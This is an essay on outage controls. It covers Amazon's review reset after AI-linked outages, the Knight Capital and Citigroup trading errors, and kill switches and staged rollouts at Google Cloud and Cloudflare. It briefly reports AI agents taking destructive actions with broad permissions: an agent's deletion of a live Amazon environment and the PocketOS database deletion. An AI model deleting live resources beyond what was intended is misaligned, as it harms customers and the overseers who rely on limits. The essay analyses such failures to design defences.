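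A rule based on the system being changed is also better than one based on whether AI assisted with the change. Under the second kind of rule, somebody has to decide what counts as assistance, and engineers in a hurry have a reason to decide that theirs doesn't. The wiki incident would be a borderline case, because the AI tool gave advice and a person acted on it. A rule covering only AI-written code would have missed that incident, the only one in which Amazon admits that an AI tool played a part.

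The reset's 90 days, counted from the 10 March meeting, ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it extended the reset, kept any of the rules or had fewer outages while they applied. The reset is therefore evidence of what Amazon thought necessary in March, but not of whether the rules reduced outages.

Amazon has since changed its guidance on how to judge engineers. When Kiro was new, managers set a goal for 80 percent of engineers to use it weekly and tracked adoption, according to Engadget. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a memo that Amazon published in October 2026, which says that AI will be at the centre of engineers' work but that it is better to measure engineers by long-term outcomes. The memo says that counts of AI usage or code changes are still useful for now, but can cause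 harm if managers turn them into targets. A quota of code changes would affect review because it gives engineers a reason to resent every extra approval.

### Was it user error?

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role caused the December outage, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was therefore a coincidence. The first two claims are plausible. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion no matter who or what requested it, just as a token with a narrower scope would have saved PocketOS's database. Amazon's diagnosis is therefore right about what to repair first.

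A person could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence, because a person might have been less likely to make it. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no error rates. Even at equal error rates, an agent could cause more outages by making more changes. Suppose an engineer with broad permissions makes five changes a day, and one change in 10,000 takes down a service. Over 250 working days a year, the engineer makes 1,250 changes, which means an outage about every eight years. An agent with the same permissions and error rate that makes fifty changes a day would cause one about every ten months.

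An agent may also use a permission in ways that the person who holds it would not. When a manager gives an engineer the right to delete an environment, the manager relies on the engineer having knowledge that the role doesn't specify, such as which environments have customers and how long a rebuild takes. An agent given the same right may not have that knowledge. Rebuilding is a sensible response to many faults in testing, so an agent could well propose it for a live service unless its context shows that the service is live.

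In a November 2026 blog post, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that an agent should at most inherit the permissions of the person operating it and in many cases should have far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. This fits poorly with the company's earlier rebuttal, because there would be little reason to give an agent fewer permissions if it were no riskier than any other tool in the same hands. Garman also urged developers to stress-test their controls because AI models sometimes act in unexpected ways.

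"User error" is a doubtful label even leaving aside the agent's role. The engineer in December had broader permissions than expected, so whoever set up that role or failed to check it shares the responsibility. Amazon's March statement was better. It still called the engineers' mistake a user error, but it added that "our systems" had let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. That points readers to the missing limit on blast radius.

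Quinn's complaint is mostly about Amazon's motives. He can't recall AWS ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine disruption, yet the company published two rebuttals in three weeks once the story involved AI. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in whether Kiro is blamed. But the Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon's internal postmortem on the December outage is not public. Outsiders would need the postmortem to check what Kiro asked for, who approved it and which permission it used.

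### What a second reviewer costs and catches

A second approval takes time from people who already have other work. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day as a result, though Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages. AI tools also let the remaining engineers produce more code, and NDTV reports that this has strained the ordinary review process. Quinn's sharpest criticism is that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off.

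A rough calculation can compare the cost of extra reviews with the cost of the outages, though all its inputs are invented except the number of systems and the lost orders. Suppose each of the 335 systems has ten critical changes a week, and an extra review takes half an hour at $100 an hour. The reviews would take 1,675 hours a week and cost about $2.2 million over thirteen weeks. Suppose also that Amazon earns $1 on an order and that half of the customers who could not buy came back later. The 5 March outage would then have cost about $3.2 million, so preventing one such failure would pay for the whole reset. The 2 March fault would have cost $60,000. If the reviews prevented only faults of that size, they would have to prevent 37 in three months to break even.

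This leaves out the damage to customers' trust and the largest hidden drawback, which is the delay to useful changes, including urgent repairs. Still, it supports Amazon's choice to confine the reset to its most critical systems. Wharton's commentary likewise recommends senior review only for changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

A reviewer is more likely to catch a fault when the danger is visible in the change itself. A colleague who saw a plan to delete and recreate a live environment would very likely have objected, so the December outage is the strongest case for two-person review. A reviewer who knew the system well might have spotted the bad advice from the wiki, but one who consulted the same wiki might have agreed with it. The faulty deployment of 5 March is harder to judge because Amazon has not explained what was wrong with the code. Mistakes in code often look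 reasonable on the page and appear only when the software runs. For those mistakes, an automated check or a gradual release is more useful than another reader.

Reviewers also tire. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that a senior Amazon security engineer has argued that human approval of AI actions breaks down under repetition. If a company sends every change to a second person, that person may approve many of them without paying much attention. The company will do better to reserve the second review for changes that could take down a service, and to use permissions to stop agents from attempting most of those changes.

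A system can apply stricter review to agents only if it can tell an agent apart from the engineer who started it. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that AWS announced a service called IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference, which opened on 30 November 2026. The service gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials. A company could then let an engineer delete an environment directly in an emergency but require a colleague's approval whenever an agent requests the same deletion. The company would still have to write that rule. Without it, an agent with the engineer's full permissions could still delete the environment, and the log would show the agent's name instead of the engineer's.

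Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will run agents across several clouds and many outside applications, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I*, 2026). An agent that needs a second approval to delete a server in AWS may need none to delete customer records in another vendor's sales application. She also advises customers who get their infrastructure, agents and security controls from a single provider to find an independent way to test those controls.

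## Trading errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Amazon has kept its postmortem private, but financial regulators have published detailed findings on two trading errors, at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup's London business in 2022. Neither involved AI. In both, software carried out a mistake faster than people responded to it. Investigators established which limits existed, which were missing and who had ignored the alerts.

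### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

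In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. A "yes" would run the new code on an updated server, but Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

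SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code on a few at a time from 27 July, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing in stages, normally a good precaution, did not reveal the mistake, apparently because orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The copy on the eighth server could therefore still start, but it could no longer detect when an order was complete and stop trading.

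### The e-mails and the attempted repair

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, resulting in more than 4 million executions covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

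Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they returned the seven healthy servers to the previous version of the code, which is often a sensible repair. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg as well.

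Disconnecting the router, SMARS, from the exchanges would have stopped the new orders without the correct diagnosis that a repair requires. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without such guidance, they had some reason to hesitate, since disconnecting a router also delays valid customer orders.

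By the end, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

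### What would have limited Knight's loss

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, though the final amount depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. In terms of the loss estimate for the refund agent, Knight needed very little time to notice the problem and nearly all of the 45 minutes to stop it. If it had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at the same rate.

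An automatic limit would have kept the loss much smaller. The account where the positions appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, and the same percentage of $2 million is roughly $140,000.

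That figure is too optimistic, because the account also held unrelated positions, and a hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted healthy trading. If Knight had instead set a looser limit of $100 million for the whole firm, the router would have reached it in about 41 seconds. Knight would have lost about $7 million, plus something for orders already on their way, and still saved more than $450 million.

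A control that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have acted even sooner. Once the router had traded all the shares in a customer's order, the control could have refused any further child orders for that customer, without anyone having to choose a dollar figure. The SEC cites the lack of this comparison as an example of Knight's insufficient monitoring.

Knight relied on a screen called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they reached their profit-and-loss limits.

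A second technician checking the installation, or a short program comparing the code on all eight servers, could have found the server that differed and prevented the episode. This is better evidence for two-person review than most of Amazon's outages, because anyone who looked could easily have seen the mistake.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. Two British regulators investigated, and each described the event in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

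The order screen had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created orders in 349 stocks totaling $444 billion.

Another part of the screen should have revealed the mistake by showing the basket's value at the previous day's price. But the data feed for that price was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

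The trading software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, which showed 18 lines at a time. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can. The window had one button to cancel everything and another to override the soft warnings. The trader chose the override without scrolling through the list. A final window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

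The FCA traces what happened to the orders:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Refused by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the next system, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
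| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup lost $48 million in nearly 14 minutes of trading, or about $3.5 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate. The algorithm the trader had selected sold less than 1 percent of what it received, mainly because it split each order into pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which traders do to get a better price. The slow pace gave someone time to notice the mistake, though nobody had chosen it as a safeguard. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

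### Why the monitoring did not stop the sale

Citigroup's software produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over to another desk, which did not escalate the alerts. That desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling around the firm to find the cause, and did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup. A separate monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

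The trader found the error by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. At 09:07 a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares, when the trader expected a bet that they would rise. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. At the average rate of loss, those last three and a half minutes cost about $12 million.

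### Warnings and blocks

A **warning** is a message that an action has crossed a threshold, and the person who receives it can still continue. A **block** prevents the action, and the person who requested it cannot override the block. A warning works only if someone reads it, understands it and changes course, while a block works even if nobody reads the message.

On 2 May the trader passed three screens that could have revealed the error, but none did. The hard blocks refused $248 billion of orders while the trader still believed the basket was worth $58 million. This is strong evidence that the blocks worked better than the screens that morning, but it does not prove that warnings are useless. When a warning leads a trader to correct a typing error, the mistaken order never reaches the market and no regulator investigates, so published cases leave out the warnings that worked.

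Another incident suggests that Citigroup's warnings had become ineffective. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk dismissed a warning about price limits that turned out to be relevant, explaining that the window appeared often because of problems with market data. Citigroup's own auditors found that year that managers did not monitor overrides of soft blocks. A firm that counts overrides can tell which warnings its staff always dismiss, and can then remove them or turn them into hard blocks.

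Citigroup refused any order for a single stock above $2 billion, but its London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without any one order exceeding the $2 billion limit. The New York desk had used a block on the total since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket, and Citigroup installed one eleven days after the incident.

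A $4 billion limit is still crude. It is 69 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold, so a mistaken order for $3 billion would pass it. London had a lower threshold of $100 million for a basket, but exceeding it only triggered a warning. When the price feed failed, the warning showed that the software could not find the total. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list of 711 to see it. A safer default would be to refuse any order whose value the software cannot calculate.

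Blocks also need maintenance. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share when its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. Elsewhere in the firm, according to the PRA, traders changed a limit on the size of electronic quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval.

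The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61.6 million. Both fines were reduced by 30 percent because Citigroup settled.

### A runaway order a year earlier

Citigroup had also had a smaller accident similar to Knight's. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to turn off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the control against duplicate orders. In May a single client's order set off about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour at 14:27. Citigroup had cancelled the order by 14:45, but by then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

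At 600 a second, reaching that number takes about half an hour, so the stream had probably been running for about ten minutes before the exchange spotted it. Citigroup's own monitoring missed the stream because it relied on notifications from the control that the bug had disabled. The PRA also reports that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all of them. A test that sent duplicate orders through the whole chain after the January change would probably have exposed the fault.

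### The American rule

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. These brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would put the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. The controls must also block orders with unreasonable prices or sizes and orders that look like duplicates. Guidance from the SEC's staff, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), applies these requirements to orders from both people and computers. The checks must be automatic if any electronic system takes part in carrying out the trade.

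The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which announced the rule, requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Therefore, only the broker can adjust the limit during the day, and a customer cannot raise it to make a larger trade. The broker may use software from another company, as long as that company is independent of the customer and the broker keeps control of the settings.

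The rule lets the broker decide the size of the limit, but the staff guidance says the broker should be ready to show why it chose the figure and how that figure meaningfully limits its exposure. An arbitrary figure unconnected to anything, like the $2 million on Knight's account, would fail this test.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight corrected that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

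### The European standard

The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), specifies a firm's required controls in more detail than the American rule does.

| Control | What it does | How it bears on the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside set prices | Knight had a similar control, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction |
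| Maximum order value | Keeps unusually large orders out of the market | Citigroup had one for each stock but none for the London desk's whole basket |
| Limit on repeated execution | Disables the system after a set number of repetitions until a designated person re-enables it | Knight's router kept executing orders it had already filled |
| Kill functionality | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel |

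The limit on repeated execution is a circuit breaker that pauses the system until a person takes responsibility for switching it back on.

Kill functionality can cancel only unfilled orders. A completed trade has passed its commit point, and the firm can only make an opposite trade at the current price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, says in a published answer that it expects a firm to be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, with one decision. The firm must therefore know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, because otherwise it can only withdraw all of them or none.

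RTS 6 also requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand. Firms must count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it, because a limit that counted only completed trades would miss a burst of unfilled orders. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk department must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it for that trade only. This allows legitimate large orders to proceed without letting traders override the controls themselves.

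Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Citigroup's software raised 284 alerts in six seconds, yet trading continued for almost 14 minutes, which suggests that fast alerts are of little use unless someone is ready to act on them.

### The rules in 2026 and trading with AI

Both sets of rules appear to remain in force. In March 2026, DFIN (2026), a company that sells compliance software, described the duties under Rule 15c3-5 as current. RTS 6, which is Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, still applies in the EU. The UK keeps its own version, although the UK government's website lists amendments that it has not yet added to the text.

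In February 2026, ESMA published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* for the national regulators that apply the EU rules. It covers pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing. It also discusses AI, because firms increasingly use it in algorithmic trading. The briefing draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* links that review to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, which is almost certainly the fall that accompanied Citigroup's order.

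The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS. It may still affect what supervisors ask for. Ireland's regulator, the Central Bank of Ireland, included it in an April notice of ESMA guidance, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

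JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any one feature of an order, such as its price, even when people intervene in the process. Trading does not count as algorithmic if the computer only chooses where to send the order. On this reading, RTS 6 would still apply to a bank whose language model proposes the size of a trade, even if a trader approves each proposal. That seems right, given how little the confirmation window achieved at Citigroup.

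### Where the comparison with business agents fails

An order for shares has a price and a quantity in a standard form, so software can multiply them and compare the result with a limit. Software can also compare the amount of a refund with a limit, but many actions that business agents take have no agreed measure of size. For example, it is not obvious whether changing a firewall rule is a larger action than correcting 500 addresses.

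The limit on repeated execution that could have stopped Knight within seconds would not have stopped a single deletion like the one at PocketOS. A company could instead classify an action by how many customers depend on the resource, whether the resource is live and what it would cost to restore. Someone would have to record that information for every resource and keep it up to date, whereas exchanges publish share prices all day. Even with those prices, Citigroup's software miscalculated the value of a basket when one feed failed.

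Trading losses are also usually a fraction of the amount traded, because a firm can sell what it bought by mistake. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, and Citigroup's loss was about 3.4 percent of what it sold. But an agent that deletes the only copy of a customer's records loses all of them, so an agent's limits need to be much tighter than a trading firm's, relative to the loss the company can withstand.

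Knight's faulty orders all left through one router, where a single check could have detected them. An agent's tools may reach several separate systems, and a limit in one doesn't apply to the others. Exchanges also monitor trading firms from outside, as Citigroup found in May 2021, but a company's customer database has no equivalent outside monitor.

Limits can themselves cause errors when an operation has several parts. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same price. Each order exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million, so the exchange rejected both. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and sent the first. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction had closed, and the unmatched purchase cost Citigroup $2.7 million. An agent that moves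 customer records by copying them to a new system and deleting the originals could fail in the same way if a limit blocked the copy but the deletion went ahead.

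## Emergency switches in the Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages of 2025

A stop control can take effect too late, and it can also cause harm. On 12 June 2025, engineers at Google had an emergency switch for the feature that was crashing Google Cloud, but they needed 40 minutes to put it into effect. On 5 December, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network delivers and filters traffic for other companies' websites, used a kill switch on some test rules, and the switch caused an outage. Neither failure involved AI agents, but both companies published detailed timelines that show how emergency switches behave in very large live systems.

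### A blank record at Google

Google Cloud checks requests through a system whose core program, Service Control, looks up the customer's policies and quotas. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database, but Google copies policy records between regions almost instantly to keep quotas consistent. Google had released new code slowly but new data all at once, according to its full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

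On 29 May, Google added code for an extra quota check to Service Control, installing it region by region. The rollout revealed no fault because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. Knight Capital's staged installation had missed its faulty server for much the same reason. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, and every region had a copy within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

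Google had built a stop control, a "red button" that could turn off the new check. But it had not put the code behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until someone turns it on for a few projects at a time. Google believes this safe default would have exposed the fault in a test environment. The company has since promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

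### Forty minutes to press the button

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes of the start of the outage and knew the cause within ten. Google had built its "red button" switch two weeks earlier, but the switch was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes into the outage. The rollout finished within 40 minutes of the start, so about three-quarters of that time went on preparing and distributing the switch. If it had been ready when the engineers knew the cause, the same 15-minute rollout would have ended at about minute 25.

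Regions recovered at different times after the check was turned off. According to Google's preliminary report (Google, 2025), every region but one had recovered by 12:48, almost two hours after the outage started. The exception was us-central1, a large region in Iowa, where the main problem lasted until 13:49. Many copies of Service Control were restarting there at the same time, and their combined requests overloaded a database table they all needed. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases.

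Service Control lacked the standard remedy for this, randomized exponential backoff. With backoff, a program whose attempt fails waits a random time of up to, say, one second before trying again. The limit doubles after each further failure, to two seconds, then four, then eight. The longer waits reduce the number of attempts, and the randomness keeps the programs from all retrying at the same moment. Suppose 6,000 copies restart and the table can answer 200 requests a second. If every copy tries once a second, the table receives thirty times what it can handle. If each copy instead tries once at a random moment in the next minute, the table receives about 100 requests a second, half of what it can handle.

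Some products then had backlogs to clear. The last of these, a service for running AI models, recovered at 18:18, seven and a half hours after the outage began, according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

### The switch that caused an outage

In December, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Its firewall needed to read up to 1 megabyte of each incoming request instead of 128 kilobytes. According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), engineers released this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

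A firewall rule at Cloudflare has a filter that selects traffic and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules, and the testing tool used a rule with this action. The kill switch correctly skipped that rule. But because the rule's action was "execute", the code that later collected the results tried to read results that did not exist. The code failed, and visitors got an error page instead of the website.

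The setting went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The fault affected customers who used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its standard set of firewall rules, and almost all of their requests failed. These customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

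Cloudflare had used this kill switch several times before, and its engineers followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to an "execute" rule. The faulty code had been there for years. Cloudflare's report names four kinds of action, and trying the switch on one rule of each kind in both the old and the new proxy would have found the fault in at most eight tests.

These outages don't justify removing kill switches. The reliability blog Surfing Complexity defends them in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), arguing that every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways, and engineers then need as many ways as possible to change it while it runs. Cloudflare evidently agreed. After an oversized data file caused a longer outage seventeen days earlier, Prince (2025) promised more global kill switches in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. However, each new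 switch also adds new code with access to everything.

### How a gradual rollout works

Cloudflare already had a safer way to release new software but had not applied it to settings. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages of this kind, describes the method.

1. Before the release, the team that owns the service chooses the measurements that count as success or failure, such as the share of requests that end in an error. It also sets the stages and the steps to take if one fails.
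2. The release system applies the change to a small group. Cloudflare starts with its own employees and then moves to customers on the free plan.
3. The system watches the measurements for a set time.
4. If they stay healthy, the system moves on to a larger group. If they do not, it restores the old version without waiting for a person, and pages the team if needed.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a minute, and a new setting makes every request fail. If the setting reaches all servers at once and engineers take 25 minutes to reverse it, 25 million requests fail. If it first goes to only 1 percent of servers, 10,000 requests fail each minute, and an automatic reversal after two minutes would limit the total to 20,000. If the automation failed and engineers again took 25 minutes, the total would be 250,000, still only 1 percent of the failures from releasing the setting everywhere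 at once.

A staged rollout limits damage most when a setting is fatal, because even a small group reveals the problem. It may miss a rarer fault. If a change breaks the service for 10 of a company's 10,000 customers, a random first group of 100 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. A second group of 1,000 would still miss them all about 35 percent of the time. This is a reason to use several stages and to include different kinds of customer in each. A rollout also can't test code that nothing triggers during the rollout, as Google found.

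### What "Code Orange" changed

Cloudflare announced its "Code Orange: Fail Small" plan on 19 December 2025 and gave it priority over all other work. The plan had three parts: gradual rollout of settings, better behaviour when a component fails, and faster emergency access for engineers. Cloudflare aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 and announced completion on 1 May in *Code Orange* (2026).

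For the first part, engineers built a system called Snapstone, which packages a setting, releases it in monitored stages and can reverse it automatically. It can handle both the kind of data file that failed in November and the kind of switch that failed in December. "In most cases", settings no longer reach the whole network instantly, so some still do.

Cloudflare's teams reviewed what each critical product does when it receives data it cannot use. Each product now keeps its last working settings where possible. Otherwise, it either lets traffic through without the usual check (failing open) or refuses it (failing closed), depending on which does less harm. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so a bad release should disrupt service for only a small share of free accounts before the system reverses it.

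Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both 2025 outages. This is plausible, since a staged release would very likely have caught either fault early, but Cloudflare is judging its own repairs.

Google made a similar promise to let Service Control fail open. This is sensible for a quota check, because the worst result is that some customers briefly exceed their quotas. It would be a bad choice for a cap on refunds, because the cap would stop applying whenever the software that enforces it failed. Safety filters are a harder case. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Failing open would have kept the models available, but without the filter. Companies whose agents depend on such a model need to decide beforehand what happens to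 half-finished work if the model becomes unavailable.

### A cleanup task that deleted too much

While Code Orange was under way, one of its own changes caused an outage. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, the customer's services become unreachable. Staff had been removing ranges by hand when customers asked, and Cloudflare wanted to automate this risky work.

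*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the failure to another empty field. The task was supposed to request a list of the ranges awaiting deletion, but it left the field for selecting them empty. The server ignored the field and returned every range, and the task began deleting them all. Testers had tried the procedure a customer would follow, but not the case in which the task changed customers' data by itself.

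The task started at 17:56 UTC and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges, or 25 percent, when an engineer shut it down at 18:46. Stopping the task prevented further withdrawals but did not restore the ranges already withdrawn. Many customers could announce their ranges again from Cloudflare's dashboard. About 300 ranges had also lost other settings, and engineers restored the last of these at 23:03, more than four hours after the stop.

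Of these failures, this one most resembles the failure of an agent with too much permission, because a program made a long series of valid deletions based on a misinterpretation of its task. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that halts changes made too fast or too broadly. The program was withdrawing about 22 ranges a minute, so a limit of 50 ranges would have stopped it in less than two and a half minutes.

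### What a stop control needs

A stop control has to act **faster than the harm spreads**, and the three outages differ sharply on this point.

| Outage | Spread of the fault | Time until engineers had stopped it | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Worldwide within seconds | 40 minutes | Failures in every region |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Whole network in about a minute | 25 minutes | 28 percent of web traffic |
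| Cloudflare, February 2026 | About 22 address ranges a minute | 50 minutes | 25 percent of customers' own ranges |

The February response was the slowest, but it still protected three quarters of the address ranges at risk. In December, every exposed customer had lost service before the first alert, so engineers could have shortened the outage but not stopped it from spreading. When a change can reach everything within a minute, a company gains more from slowing the change than from training people to react faster.

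The control must also be **independent of the system that is failing**. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed. In November, many customers could not log in to change their own settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. Google's public status page failed along with Google Cloud, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Ventrata, whose checkout and payments were disrupted, had warned its own customers about twenty minutes before that notice.

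An agent's owner could face the same problem. Google's June outage disrupted its permissions service and web console, but virtual machines that were already running kept running. A company that planned to stop an agent by revoking its Google Cloud permissions might have been unable to do so, while the agent could still reach systems elsewhere. The company would have needed another way to stop it, such as disabling the agent's key at the payment company.

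Cloudflare built backup access for 18 key services and gave it to more people than the handful who previously had it. An emergency route around the normal security checks is also useful to an attacker, so the company has to log its use and keep it narrow.

Rehearsal tests both the people and the switch. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff practised using the emergency routes. Such a drill would reveal a lost password or an unclear procedure, but it would not have found the December bug unless someone had also used the kill switch on an "execute" rule. Teams can rehearse a switch on 1 percent of live servers to limit the damage from a mistake.

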